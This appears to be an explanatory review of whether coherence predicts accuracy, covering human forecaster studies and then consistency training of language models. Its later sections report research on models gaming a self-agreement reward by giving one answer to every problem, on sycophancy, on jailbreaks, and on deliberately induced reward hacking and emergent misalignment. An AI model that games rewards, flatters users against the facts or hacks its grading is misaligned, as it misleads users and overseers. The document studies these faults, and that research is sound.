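Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested coherentising and weighting on general-knowledge questions. They had 58 psychology students judge four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, one set stated that Armstrong was first on the moon, that he was not, that Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Coherentising and weighting together gave results up to 30% better than a simple average of the students' answers. According to Mandel and colleagues, weighting improved the results substantially beyond what coherentising had achieved.

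In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019) either asked people for probabilities directly or worked them out from people's relative judgements. Adjusting the probabilities to make them coherent improved accuracy in every case, and more coherent people tended to be more accurate. Giving more weight to these people's judgements could also improve accuracy, but the gain depended on how the researchers asked the questions and calculated the weights. The gain was also larger on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones, so coherence on one set of questions was a weaker guide to what someone knew about others.

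### What cut the analysts' errors by 61%?

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, and it reduced their errors by 61%. Each analyst read about a person from an imaginary region with four tribes, and learned how large each tribe was, how common 12 features were in each, and which features the person had. The analysts then gave the probability that the person belonged to each tribe. If the features are unrelated within each tribe, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes.

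The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 154% among analysts who worked as they liked and 177% among those who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average gap between an answer and the correct probability.

| Answers | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' original answers | 0.23 |
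| The same, coherentised | 0.15 |
| The same, coherentised and averaged over all 50 analysts | 0.09 |
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Random numbers, coherentised | 0.21 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |

Coherentising the analysts' answers reduced the error by 35%, and averaging the coherentised answers with equal weight for each analyst brought the total reduction to 61%. When Mandel and colleagues weighted the analysts by coherence instead, the average did slightly worse.

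Most of the improvement did not depend on what the analysts knew. Coherentising reduced the error of random numbers by about the same proportion, because most of the original numbers were too high. Someone who ignored the evidence and said 25% for every tribe would have had an error of 0.135, lower than the average analyst's even after coherentising. Averaging coherentised random numbers pulls them towards 25%, so averaging can also reduce error without any knowledge.

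But the 50 analysts' average was more accurate than answering 25% for every tribe, so their answers contained some information. Averages from larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random numbers. Each analyst apparently had a little knowledge mixed with a lot of error, and averaging cancelled some of the error.

### Why weighting works on some tasks

Collins and colleagues reanalysed six experiments to find out when coherence weighting helps. Two were the quizzes with 58 students. The other four, with 2,858 people, concerned an imaginary island with two species of turtle. Participants received some of the probabilities linking species and genes and had to estimate the rest, which they could calculate exactly with Bayes' theorem. The researchers coherentised all the answers, then repeatedly drew random groups of up to 100 people and combined their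 answers. Because the answers were already coherent, any further gain came from the weights.

In the best case, weighting reduced the error by 21.4% on the quizzes and by 38.0% on the turtle problems, compared with equal weights. Collins and colleagues think it worked for different reasons in the two tasks. In the turtle problems, people who understood Bayes' theorem had everything they needed to reach the correct answers, and the same understanding made their answers coherent. In the quizzes, people couldn't use probability to work out facts such as who first walked on the moon, but coherence helped to identify those who already knew them.

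The two quizzes support this explanation. In one, students judged a statement from every other topic before returning to the next statement about the moon. In the other, they judged all the statements on a topic in a row. Weighting by coherence helped more when the statements were far apart, even though people can more easily see how their answers fit together when the statements are adjacent. In simulated groups of two, it beat equal weights more than 82% of the time with separated statements and as little as 59% of the time with adjacent ones.

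When the statements are far apart, a student who is guessing will probably forget the earlier figures and contradict them, while a student who knows the answer will stay coherent without having to remember those figures. When the statements are next to each other, guessers can make their numbers add up too, so coherence is weaker evidence of knowledge. The students took part in two separate experiments of about 30 people each, so other differences between the groups may also have mattered.

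Part of the 21.4% may come from how Collins and colleagues measured error. They used the plain distance between a probability and the truth, which rewards exaggeration, and strong weights often favoured people who were both coherent and completely certain. But Karvetski and colleagues used the Brier score, which does not reward exaggeration, and still found that weighting helped.

When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on all the other topics, the benefit was much smaller, and it almost disappeared in the quiz with adjacent statements. Coherence about one topic, such as the moon landing, was mainly a sign of knowledge about that topic. Coherence on some questions was a better sign of knowledge on others in the turtle problems, where the same theorem solves every question.

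Some people were coherent without knowing the answers. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to every question, which was perfectly coherent but off by about 25 points on average. Strong weighting gave them as much influence as experts, and larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so accuracy sometimes fell as groups grew. People who are certain of a wrong answer cause the same problem. Someone who is sure that Aldrin was first on the moon, and therefore that Armstrong was not, is as coherent as someone who knows the truth.

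Coherence can also go with accuracy among equally knowledgeable people, because some of them answer less carefully. Suppose two people both have good reason to give rain a 60% chance, but one person's answers vary at random by about 5 points and the other's by about 20. If someone asks them separately about rain and no rain, the second person's two answers will usually add up to something further from 100%, and their answer about rain will usually be further from 60%. But the total doesn't show errors that cancel out. Answers of 80% for rain and 20% for no rain are each 20 points off, yet they add up to 100%.

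### The case against coherence

Some studies have found no link between coherence and calibration. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, describe a 1994 study by Wright and others in which self-rated snooker experts were more coherent than novices when judging the chance that at least one of two events would happen. But people's coherence was unrelated to their calibration. In a 1988 study, Wright and others calculated the probabilities of combined events from people's judgements of the simpler ones. This made the figures coherent, but they were no better calibrated than the figures people gave directly.

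Wright and colleagues compare a coherent but inaccurate judge to a metre rule that is 99 centimetres long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time. Collins and colleagues reply that the early studies were too small to detect a moderate link between coherence and accuracy. Contradictions in opposite directions could also cancel out when the studies measured coherence, but not when they measured accuracy, which could hide a link. Someone who knows nothing can be well calibrated, so the finding does not show whether the more coherent people knew more.

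In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) looked directly at what people knew. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, an interviewer asked men, nearly all of them economists, about PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer. The interviewer told them that among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the cancer. The men then estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. To be consistent with the figures they were given, the first estimate must be half the second. Answers of 34% and 68% satisfy this rule, and so do 5% and 10%.

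Berg and colleagues measured accuracy using the men's estimates of an American man's lifetime risk of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Among 125 respondents, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04, practically zero. The 24 perfectly consistent men were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, and the others by a factor of about 2.5, though this difference is not quite statistically significant. The two least accurate men were both perfectly consistent.

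This is good evidence that people can be consistent without knowing the facts, but the survey made a link between consistency and accuracy hard to find. It measured consistency on one pair of questions and accuracy on another, and Collins and colleagues found that coherence carries over poorly between questions of fact. The two consistency questions also came one after the other, so an economist who knew the rule could guess one answer and double or halve it to get the other, without knowing anything about cancer.

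Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, ask whether contradictions do any harm. They searched for studies in which people with circular preferences repeatedly lost money through trades that exploited those preferences. They found 107 articles on the subject, but none contained an example. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related contradictions, only four included a test of whether the contradictions cost people money. In all four, trades that exploited the contradictions made them either much rarer or less costly. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of harm, but received little useful evidence. They acknowledge that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none.

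They also show that an incoherent belief can be closer to the truth than a coherent one. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent but dangerously wrong. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it does not is slightly incoherent, but would make much better decisions about treatment.

For probabilities about facts, however, incoherence measurably reduces accuracy. The British analysts' errors fell by 35% when someone else corrected their totals. Even if contradictions never cost anyone money, the quizzes suggest that they can help show which expert knows more, at least about the question at hand and when coherence is hard to achieve by guessing.

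### What changes when people learn to be coherent

In all these studies of coherence and accuracy, nobody trained or paid the participants to be coherent. The link between the two depended on some people being coherent because they knew the answers, while others did not notice or care that their numbers contradicted each other. Teaching everyone to avoid contradictions could weaken that link.

Suppose half of a group is informed and gets 90% of questions right, while the other half guesses and gets 50% right. Before training, the informed people are coherent on 80% of topics and the guessers on 20%. Training then makes people more coherent but teaches them nothing about the topics.

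| | Informed people coherent | Guessers coherent | Correct when coherent | Correct when incoherent | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 20% | 82% | 58% | 70% |
| After some training | 95% | 80% | 72% | 58% | 70% |
| After full training | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Before training on coherence, coherent answers are much more likely to be correct than incoherent ones. After some training, an incoherent answer is still a warning sign, but incoherent answers are rare, and a coherent answer is only weak evidence of knowledge. After full training, coherence no longer helps distinguish those who know the answer from those who are guessing. The group's answers are far more coherent than before but correct exactly as often. This doesn't require the guessers to deceive anyone on purpose, since they may just be doing what their teacher asked.

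Training can also remove a benefit of incoherent answers. Suppose someone judges the chance of rain and the chance of no rain separately, and each answer has its own random error of about 10 points. Coherentising the answers so that they add up to 100% averages out some of this error, leaving about 7 points. If the person instead learns to get the second answer by subtracting the first from 100%, the answers are always coherent, but the error stays at about 10 points because the second answer adds no information.

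The link between coherence and accuracy may not weaken if the lesson helps people find the right answers. Teaching Bayes' theorem to participants in the turtle experiments should make them both more coherent and more accurate, because the right answers follow from the theorem and the information they received. Mandel and colleagues mention a 2015 study in which training in this kind of reasoning improved intelligence analysts' performance. People might also respond to a contradiction by thinking harder about the subject, as Brown and Lindley's official did. The link is most likely to weaken when people can remove contradictions by arithmetic alone.

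The same concern applies to language models. Agreement among a model's answers can help predict which are correct, but developers can also train a model to give consistent answers. For people, the concern matters most when there are no results to check. Wright and colleagues advise that if experts have had no chance to learn from feedback and nobody can verify their judgements, the only strategy left is to make sure the judgements are coherent. If the experts do this by adjusting their numbers, their coherence no longer helps anyone decide whom to believe.

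None of these experiments directly tested whether training people to be coherent makes coherence a weaker sign of knowledge. The comparison between separated and adjacent statements comes closest, since it shows that coherence became less useful when it was easier to achieve. But it changed the order of the questions and didn't involve any training. For a direct test, researchers could teach coherence to a randomly chosen half of a group, or pay them for it, and then give everyone the same quiz with separated statements. If coherence predicted accuracy less well in that half than in the other, the teaching or payment would have made it a weaker sign of knowledge.

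## Does training a model to agree with itself make it more accurate?

Researchers can test this more directly in language models than in people, by rewarding a model for giving consistent answers to thousands of questions and then checking its accuracy on different questions. Accuracy has risen in some of these experiments, stayed the same in others, and collapsed in one while the model agreed with itself almost perfectly.

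### Rewarding sets of answers

Developers usually train a model by scoring each answer separately. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this misses faults that appear only when comparing answers. For example, a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

They propose a consistency function, φ, which scores a whole set of related questions and answers. In its simplest form, φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not. Two wordings of one question should get the same answer, for instance, while a statement and its negation should get opposite ones. Developers can then add this score to the ordinary training objective and look for the model that maximises

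L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

Here θ stands for the model's internal settings and L for the ordinary objective, such as how well the model reproduces known correct answers. The *x*s are the related questions, the *y*s are the model's answers, and E is the average over many sampled answers. The number λ sets how much consistency counts. Developers can instead consider only models that are strictly consistent. A third option is to find the consistent set of answer probabilities closest to the model's own and train the model towards it.

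Pres and colleagues give several reasons for training models to agree with themselves. Developers are running out of new text to train on, and many consistency scores can be computed without an answer key. It is also often easier to tell whether two answers agree than to produce the right one, so a language model can do the judging. They also hope that training a model on some kinds of consistency will make it more consistent in other ways.

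They also warn that a model can satisfy φ in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent this, they recommend keeping the ordinary objective or penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasting models against ten rules of probability. A model that knows nothing and answers 50% to every question passes seven of them. The table shows five of the ten rules and includes a second model that also knows nothing but treats each basic question as a separate coin flip.

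| Check | Rule | Always 50% | Separate coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Same probability in any wording | Passes | Passes |
| Evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | Passes | Passes |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | Fails (0.25 and 0.5) | Passes (0.25 and 0.25) |
| Either | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | Fails (0.5 and 1) | Passes (0.75 and 0.75) |

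Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% passes the first three checks, but they expect a model to need a consistent picture of the world to pass a wide variety of them. This seems too hopeful, because the second model passes all ten by recognising "and", "or" and "if" and doing the arithmetic. Its Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25, the same as Doctor A's.

Keeping the ordinary objective rules out both strategies on questions with known answers. But a model could still learn those answers and give 50% for everything else.

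### Betting against a contradiction

Paleka and colleagues measure how badly a set of forecasts breaks the rules by calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee from it, whatever happens. For this arbitrage measure, they treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated bookmaker. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* receives ln *q* − ln *p* dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*) dollars if it does not. A negative amount is a loss.

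Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning. The trader moves both prices to 50%:

| Price moved from 60% to 50% | Candidate wins | Candidate does not win |
|---|---|---|
| "The candidate will win" | −$0.18 | +$0.22 |
| "The candidate will not win" | +$0.22 | −$0.18 |
| Total | +$0.04 | +$0.04 |

The trader makes about four cents either way. A model fails a check if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent, which is roughly what the trader would make if the two forecasts were 50% and 60%. A contradiction of the same size gives the trader a larger profit when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the correct total by ten points, but would give the trader almost six cents.

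Paleka and colleagues use a second measure, which they call frequentist. It compares each contradiction with the random error a forecaster would make by estimating every probability from a limited number of simulations.

### Are more consistent models better forecasters?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 based on news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They compared how much each model contradicted itself with its Brier score. A positive correlation means models with more contradictions tended to make worse forecasts.

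| Predictor of a worse Brier score | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions on the negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Contradictions on the paraphrase check | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Contradictions on the conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Contradictions on all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors in a general-knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

A model can pass the negation check by always saying 50%, but it can't pass the conditional check that way. The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the negation check gave opposite results on the two sets. Overall, the arbitrage measure predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, although the frequentist measure did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. Stronger models do better at most things, which may explain part of the link. The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier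 score worse than 0.25, and the remaining group was small.

More recent models show a similar link. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They put each question in a separate conversation, then calculated how much profit per dollar staked a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's own odds. One model gave two neighbouring ranges chances of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A trader who bet on each part and against the whole would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

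Across the 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Models could therefore differ a lot in coherence but only slightly in accuracy. *Latent Coherence* (2026) also found that persistent incoherence was a sign of error in seven leading models.

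Easier checks are less informative. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models did very well on two simple checks, including one of whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes were consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked one model about all 14 events for a stock in a single message, its contradictions almost disappeared. As in the quiz with adjacent statements, the model needed no extra knowledge to stay coherent this way.

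### Correcting a model's forecasts

These correlations do not show what happens when someone removes a model's contradictions. To find out, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects the answers of an existing model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It works as follows:

1. Take a question and write the related questions that a check needs, such as its negation.
2. Ask the model for a probability for each.
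3. Find the consistent probabilities that a trader would move the prices to.
4. Return the new probability for the original question.

The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three wordings of a question. The program may correct the first wording using the second, which gives about 55%, and the second using the third, which gives about 65%, so the two still disagree. Repeating the whole procedure on its own output reduces such gaps, and the researchers did this up to four times with some checks. The evidence check also needs a question about another, related event, so for that check they corrected the forecast up to four times, using a new event each time.

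The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Check used for the correction | Contradictions on that check | Contradictions on the conditional check | Contradictions on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
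| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each version became more consistent on the checks it used. For instance, the share of failures on the negation check fell from 43% to 9%. But the same correction more than doubled the contradictions on the conditional check, and the forecasts became less accurate. Two of the four versions had slightly better Brier scores than the original model, and the other two had slightly worse ones. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve consistency on other checks or accuracy.

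This is consistent with de Finetti's result that repairing a contradiction can guarantee a better score, because that guarantee covers all the forecasts in the contradiction together, while ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. Suppose a model gives A a 90% chance and "not A" a 30% chance. ArbitrageForecaster changes these to 82% and 18%, which improves their total logarithmic score whether or not A happens. But if A happens, the forecast for A alone gets worse, with its squared error rising from 0.01 to 0.03. If the model forecasts less accurately when a question contains a "not", this correction will often mix a good answer with a worse one.

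The evidence check is the most promising of the four. To correct a forecast about A, the program asks how likely A would be if another event B happened and if it did not. This may bring in something the model had overlooked, much as Brown and Lindley's official remembered considerations he had left out when he compared his own answers. Paleka and colleagues expected this version to improve accuracy for that reason, but they consider the evidence unclear. They suggest comparing this version with a model that only reasons through the related questions before answering.

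### Later experiments with training

ArbitrageForecaster changes a model's answers but not the model. Training could have a deeper effect, because a model that has to satisfy many checks at once might learn to reason differently. Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality* using the guaranteed profit as a penalty during training. He stresses that developers would still need other training signals, since a coherent model can have terrible beliefs.

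Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model on the outcomes of real events. They generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles and rewarded the model for correct answers and for stating suitable confidence in them, but not for consistency. The model became more accurate and better calibrated on later events. It also became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, improving by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the frequentist one.

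Some of the 44% may come from less extreme forecasts, because the arbitrage measure heavily penalises contradictions near 0% and 100%. Still, the result resembles Pulakos's experiment with workplace raters, in which people trained to be accurate also became less lenient. Consistency can improve as a by-product of better forecasting, even though correcting contradictions did not reliably make forecasts better.

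Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models for a kind of consistency. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Those answers add no information about the question, so the model's probabilities should stay the same on average. But Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities on a question from a common-sense quiz drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

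The researchers then trained models to give the settled probabilities from the start, which greatly reduced the drift and improved calibration. Like calibration feedback for people, this improved the models' reporting without adding to their knowledge. The improvement was more than cosmetic, unlike that of the model that always gives 50%, because the trained models still answered the questions as well as before.

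Neither experiment overturns the finding about ArbitrageForecaster. The model in the first experiment learned from real outcomes, and consistency training in the second preserved accuracy without raising it.

### Training on the majority answer

Another kind of consistency training has raised accuracy, at least for a while. In 2025, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which trains a model on questions without any answer key:

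1. Have the model answer the same question many times.
2. Treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 if it did not.
4. Adjust the model to make the rewarded attempts more likely, and repeat with other questions.

Training a model to agree with itself can make it more accurate because a maths problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct attempts agree more often than mistaken ones. But if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, the training rewards the mistake.

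Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. The table shows what happens if training makes the model always give the answer it originally gave most often to each question, and what happens if it gives the same answer to all 100 questions.

| | Attempts that match the majority | Correct attempts | Correct majority answers |
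|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 54% | 60% |
| Always the original majority answer | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| One fixed answer to every question | 100% | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

In the second row, single answers improve from 54% to 60% correct. But you could get 60% without training by asking the original model several times and taking a vote. The trained model has also stopped giving the right answer to 40 of the questions, so asking it again no longer helps. The last row has exactly the same reward as the second.

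TTRL did better than this simple example suggests. It more than doubled the score of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The trained models also beat the majority vote of the original models. Training therefore did more than make the models repeat their original majority answers, probably because training on some problems improved their answers to others.

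Later the same year, in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues showed how this kind of training can fail. At first, their model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. After longer training, its rate of agreement rose nearly to the maximum and its accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to unrelated problems, as in the last row of the table. This was the easiest way to agree with itself, and the reward depended only on agreement, not on whether the answers were correct.

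The researchers could delay or avoid the collapse by stopping training early, using easier problems, or taking the majority answers from an earlier version of the model. Using an earlier version helps because the model cannot change answers that are already fixed. But developers need some questions with known answers to know when to stop.

### Adding a memory of earlier votes

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, also uses a model's past answers to keep its labels stable. It trains models that compare two chatbot answers, write a critique and pick the better one. Developers use such verdicts to train other models. ConsistRM takes eight verdicts on each pair and combines the vote with the labels it gave that pair earlier in training. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first answer, but three of four earlier labels favoured the second. If the first answer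 counts as −1 and the second as +1, the averages are −0.25 and +0.5. Their sum is positive, so ConsistRM rewards the model for choosing the second answer.

The table shows the average score of the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on five sets of test questions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 71.7 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |
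| ConsistRM without the earlier labels | 70.4 |

Majority voting brought only a small gain, which Liang and colleagues attribute to labels that became more biased late in training. Without its earlier labels, ConsistRM did slightly worse than the untrained model. The full method did better than training on human labels. Because the test questions came from other collections, the gain is modest evidence of new knowledge.

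Human labels still played a small part, because the researchers left out training examples on which all eight of the model's verdicts already matched the human label. Some of the improvement reflects steadier judgement. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved most, from 50.0 to 56.1, on a test that counts a verdict only if the model picks the right answer whichever of the two answers is shown first.

ConsistRM also gives a small bonus to critiques that closely resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair. In one variant, Liang and colleagues rewarded confidence instead, measured by how much probability the model gave to the last 128 tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote. On two of the tests, Qwen3-4B's average score was 68.2 with the original bonus, 66.7 with neither bonus, and 65.4 with the confidence bonus. Rewarding confidence was therefore worse than giving no bonus, though the model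 still scored slightly higher than the untrained model's 64.3.

Liang and colleagues think the model learned to write with confidence even when it was wrong, and that its critiques became too uniform. The scores fit this explanation but do not prove it. A model can raise its confidence in its own words without comparing the two answers any more carefully, so this bonus was probably easier to earn without any gain in accuracy.

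### Searching for the truth inside a model

Before these training methods, researchers had tried to use consistency to find out what a model already knows. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which leaves the model unchanged. They took yes-or-no questions and wrote each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal activity and give each version a probability of being true. The probe had no answer key and simply minimised

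(p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 100%. The second is zero only if at least one of the probabilities is zero, which rules out the easy solution of always saying 50%. The whole loss is therefore zero only if the probe gives one version 100% and the other 0%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly.

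In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can bring this loss to exactly zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe gives the "yes" version 100% and the "no" version 0% if the question has the property, and does the reverse if it doesn't. These probabilities have nothing to do with the right answers. A probe that gives every wrong answer 100% and every right answer 0% also has a loss of zero.

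The proof assumes a probe that can detect any property, but the simple probes in CCS could detect only some. The problem also appeared in practice, though. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words, such as "banana" or "shed", to each text, probes often learned to tell the words apart. When the text included the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, probes could learn to predict her opinion instead of the right answer. CCS had apparently worked earlier because the difference between true and false happened to be one of the most prominent in the model's internal activity.

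Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for a set of true-or-false labels for many examples at once, and scores each set on two things. The first is mutual predictability, which is how much probability the model gives to each example's label when it sees all the other examples with their labels. The second is logical consistency. For instance, a set loses points if it labels both "answer A is better than B" and "answer B is better than A" as true. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and changes labels, mostly keeping changes that improve the score.

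Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels they had found. This worked about as well as training on the correct labels when the models had to check solutions to maths problems or recognise common misconceptions. It worked better than training on labels from paid crowd workers when the models had to judge which chatbot answer was more helpful. Judged by their accuracy on new questions, the models had gained knowledge, although they probably already had most of what they needed.

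The CCS loss considers one question at a time, so any rule that gives opposite answers to the two versions satisfies it. ICM differs mainly in comparing labels across questions, using everything the model learned from its original training to judge whether they belong together. If the labels mark true and false claims, the model can recognise the pattern and use what it knows about the world to predict a missing label. Random labels don't help it do this. The logical rules help to exclude easy patterns, such as giving every example the same label.

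Farquhar and colleagues' objection still partly applies to ICM. If half the examples contained "banana" and the other half "shed", labels based on those words would also be easy to predict, unless they broke one of the logical rules. The method works only if truth, or whatever else the researchers want to find, is the pattern the model recognises most readily. When Wen and colleagues used it to look for an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, because the model didn't recognise that pattern more readily than any other.

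## Can consistency training make a model's existing faults more stable?

Training on majority answers reinforces whatever a model already says most often, right or wrong. Some developers instead train a model to copy the answers it gives under good conditions, mainly to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who have the facts wrong. This works well if the copied answers are good, but it can reinforce any fault they already contain.

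### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When asked how oil spills affect plants, the model produced an argument that a spill usually leaves fewer nutrients. When the prompt hinted at a different answer, its argument was that the oil would break down and leave more nutrients, without mentioning the hint.

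Their remedy, bias-augmented consistency training, has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any hint, and keep its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a misleading cue to the question, such as a user's remark that a particular answer seems right.
3. Train the model to respond to the new prompt with the reasoning and answer from step 1.

The method needs no answer key. The cue points to a randomly chosen answer, so it is sometimes correct, and the model learns to ignore the cue rather than avoid the answer it points to.

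Before consistency training, GPT-3.5 chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it. After training, the gap was 3 points. Training the model instead on its own answers to prompts without cues reduced the gap only to 16 points. Consistency training also made the model less sensitive to eight kinds of cue that the training did not include; their average effect fell from 43 to 27 points. For example, the model changed a correct answer less often when a user asked "Are you sure?"

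But the model was still just as likely to change its verdict when two options swapped places. Chua and colleagues point out that such a prompt contains no misleading text to ignore, and that nobody can write a version without an order. The training also didn't make answers more alike across paraphrases.

Accuracy on prompts without cues was 62.9% before training and 61.5% after. The model had therefore become better at using what it knew when someone suggested a wrong answer, without gaining new knowledge. It may also have learned to ignore too much. Its accuracy fell from 52% to 45% on some tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes.

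Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version that works on a model's internal activity. A language model passes a prompt through a series of layers, which keep updating a list of numbers for each token. Activation consistency training makes these numbers similar for the clean prompt and the one with the cue, by minimising the average of

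‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts have at the end. Here *h* stands for the numbers in the model during training, and *h₀* for those in the original model. Because *h₀* is fixed, the model can only reduce the gap by changing how it processes the prompt with the cue.

The table shows how often models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

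| Model | Before training | Activation consistency training | Bias-augmented consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 64% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 87% | 89% |

Both methods clearly reduced sycophancy in the four Gemma models, but only slightly in Gemini, which was the least sycophantic to begin with. Scores on a general-knowledge exam without cues changed by at most 2.5 points.

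Irpan and colleagues also used the methods against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. They trained only on requests that the model refused when asked directly. They warn that both methods assume the model behaves well on clean prompts, and that without this filter, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

### What happens when the model starts with a fault

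Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested for this danger by giving models a fault before consistency training. They used four faults and seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Fault | Meaning | How they produced and measured it | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading | Training on harmless examples of cheating, then 24 tasks that a model could cheat on | 76% |
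| Emergent misalignment | Harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects | Training on risky financial advice, then 56 open-ended questions | 18% |
| Spurious correlation | Relying on a pattern that only happens to hold in the training data | Restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with good ratings, then reviews in which it did not | 40% |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with the user against the facts | About 20 sums in which the model confirmed users' correct answers, then sums in which users were wrong | 78% |

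They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were the methods that copy behaviour from clean prompts. In the other five, which they call label-generation methods, the model writes new answers and then trains on them:

- **Self-confidence:** the model writes three answers, and the program keeps the one to which the model gave the highest average probability.
- **Diverse decoding:** the model writes three answers using different procedures, and a second model chooses one.
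- **Multi-view consistency:** the model answers directly, step by step and in a structured format. The program keeps the direct answer only if it matches at least one of the others.
- **Self-refinement:** the model writes a draft and then an improved version.
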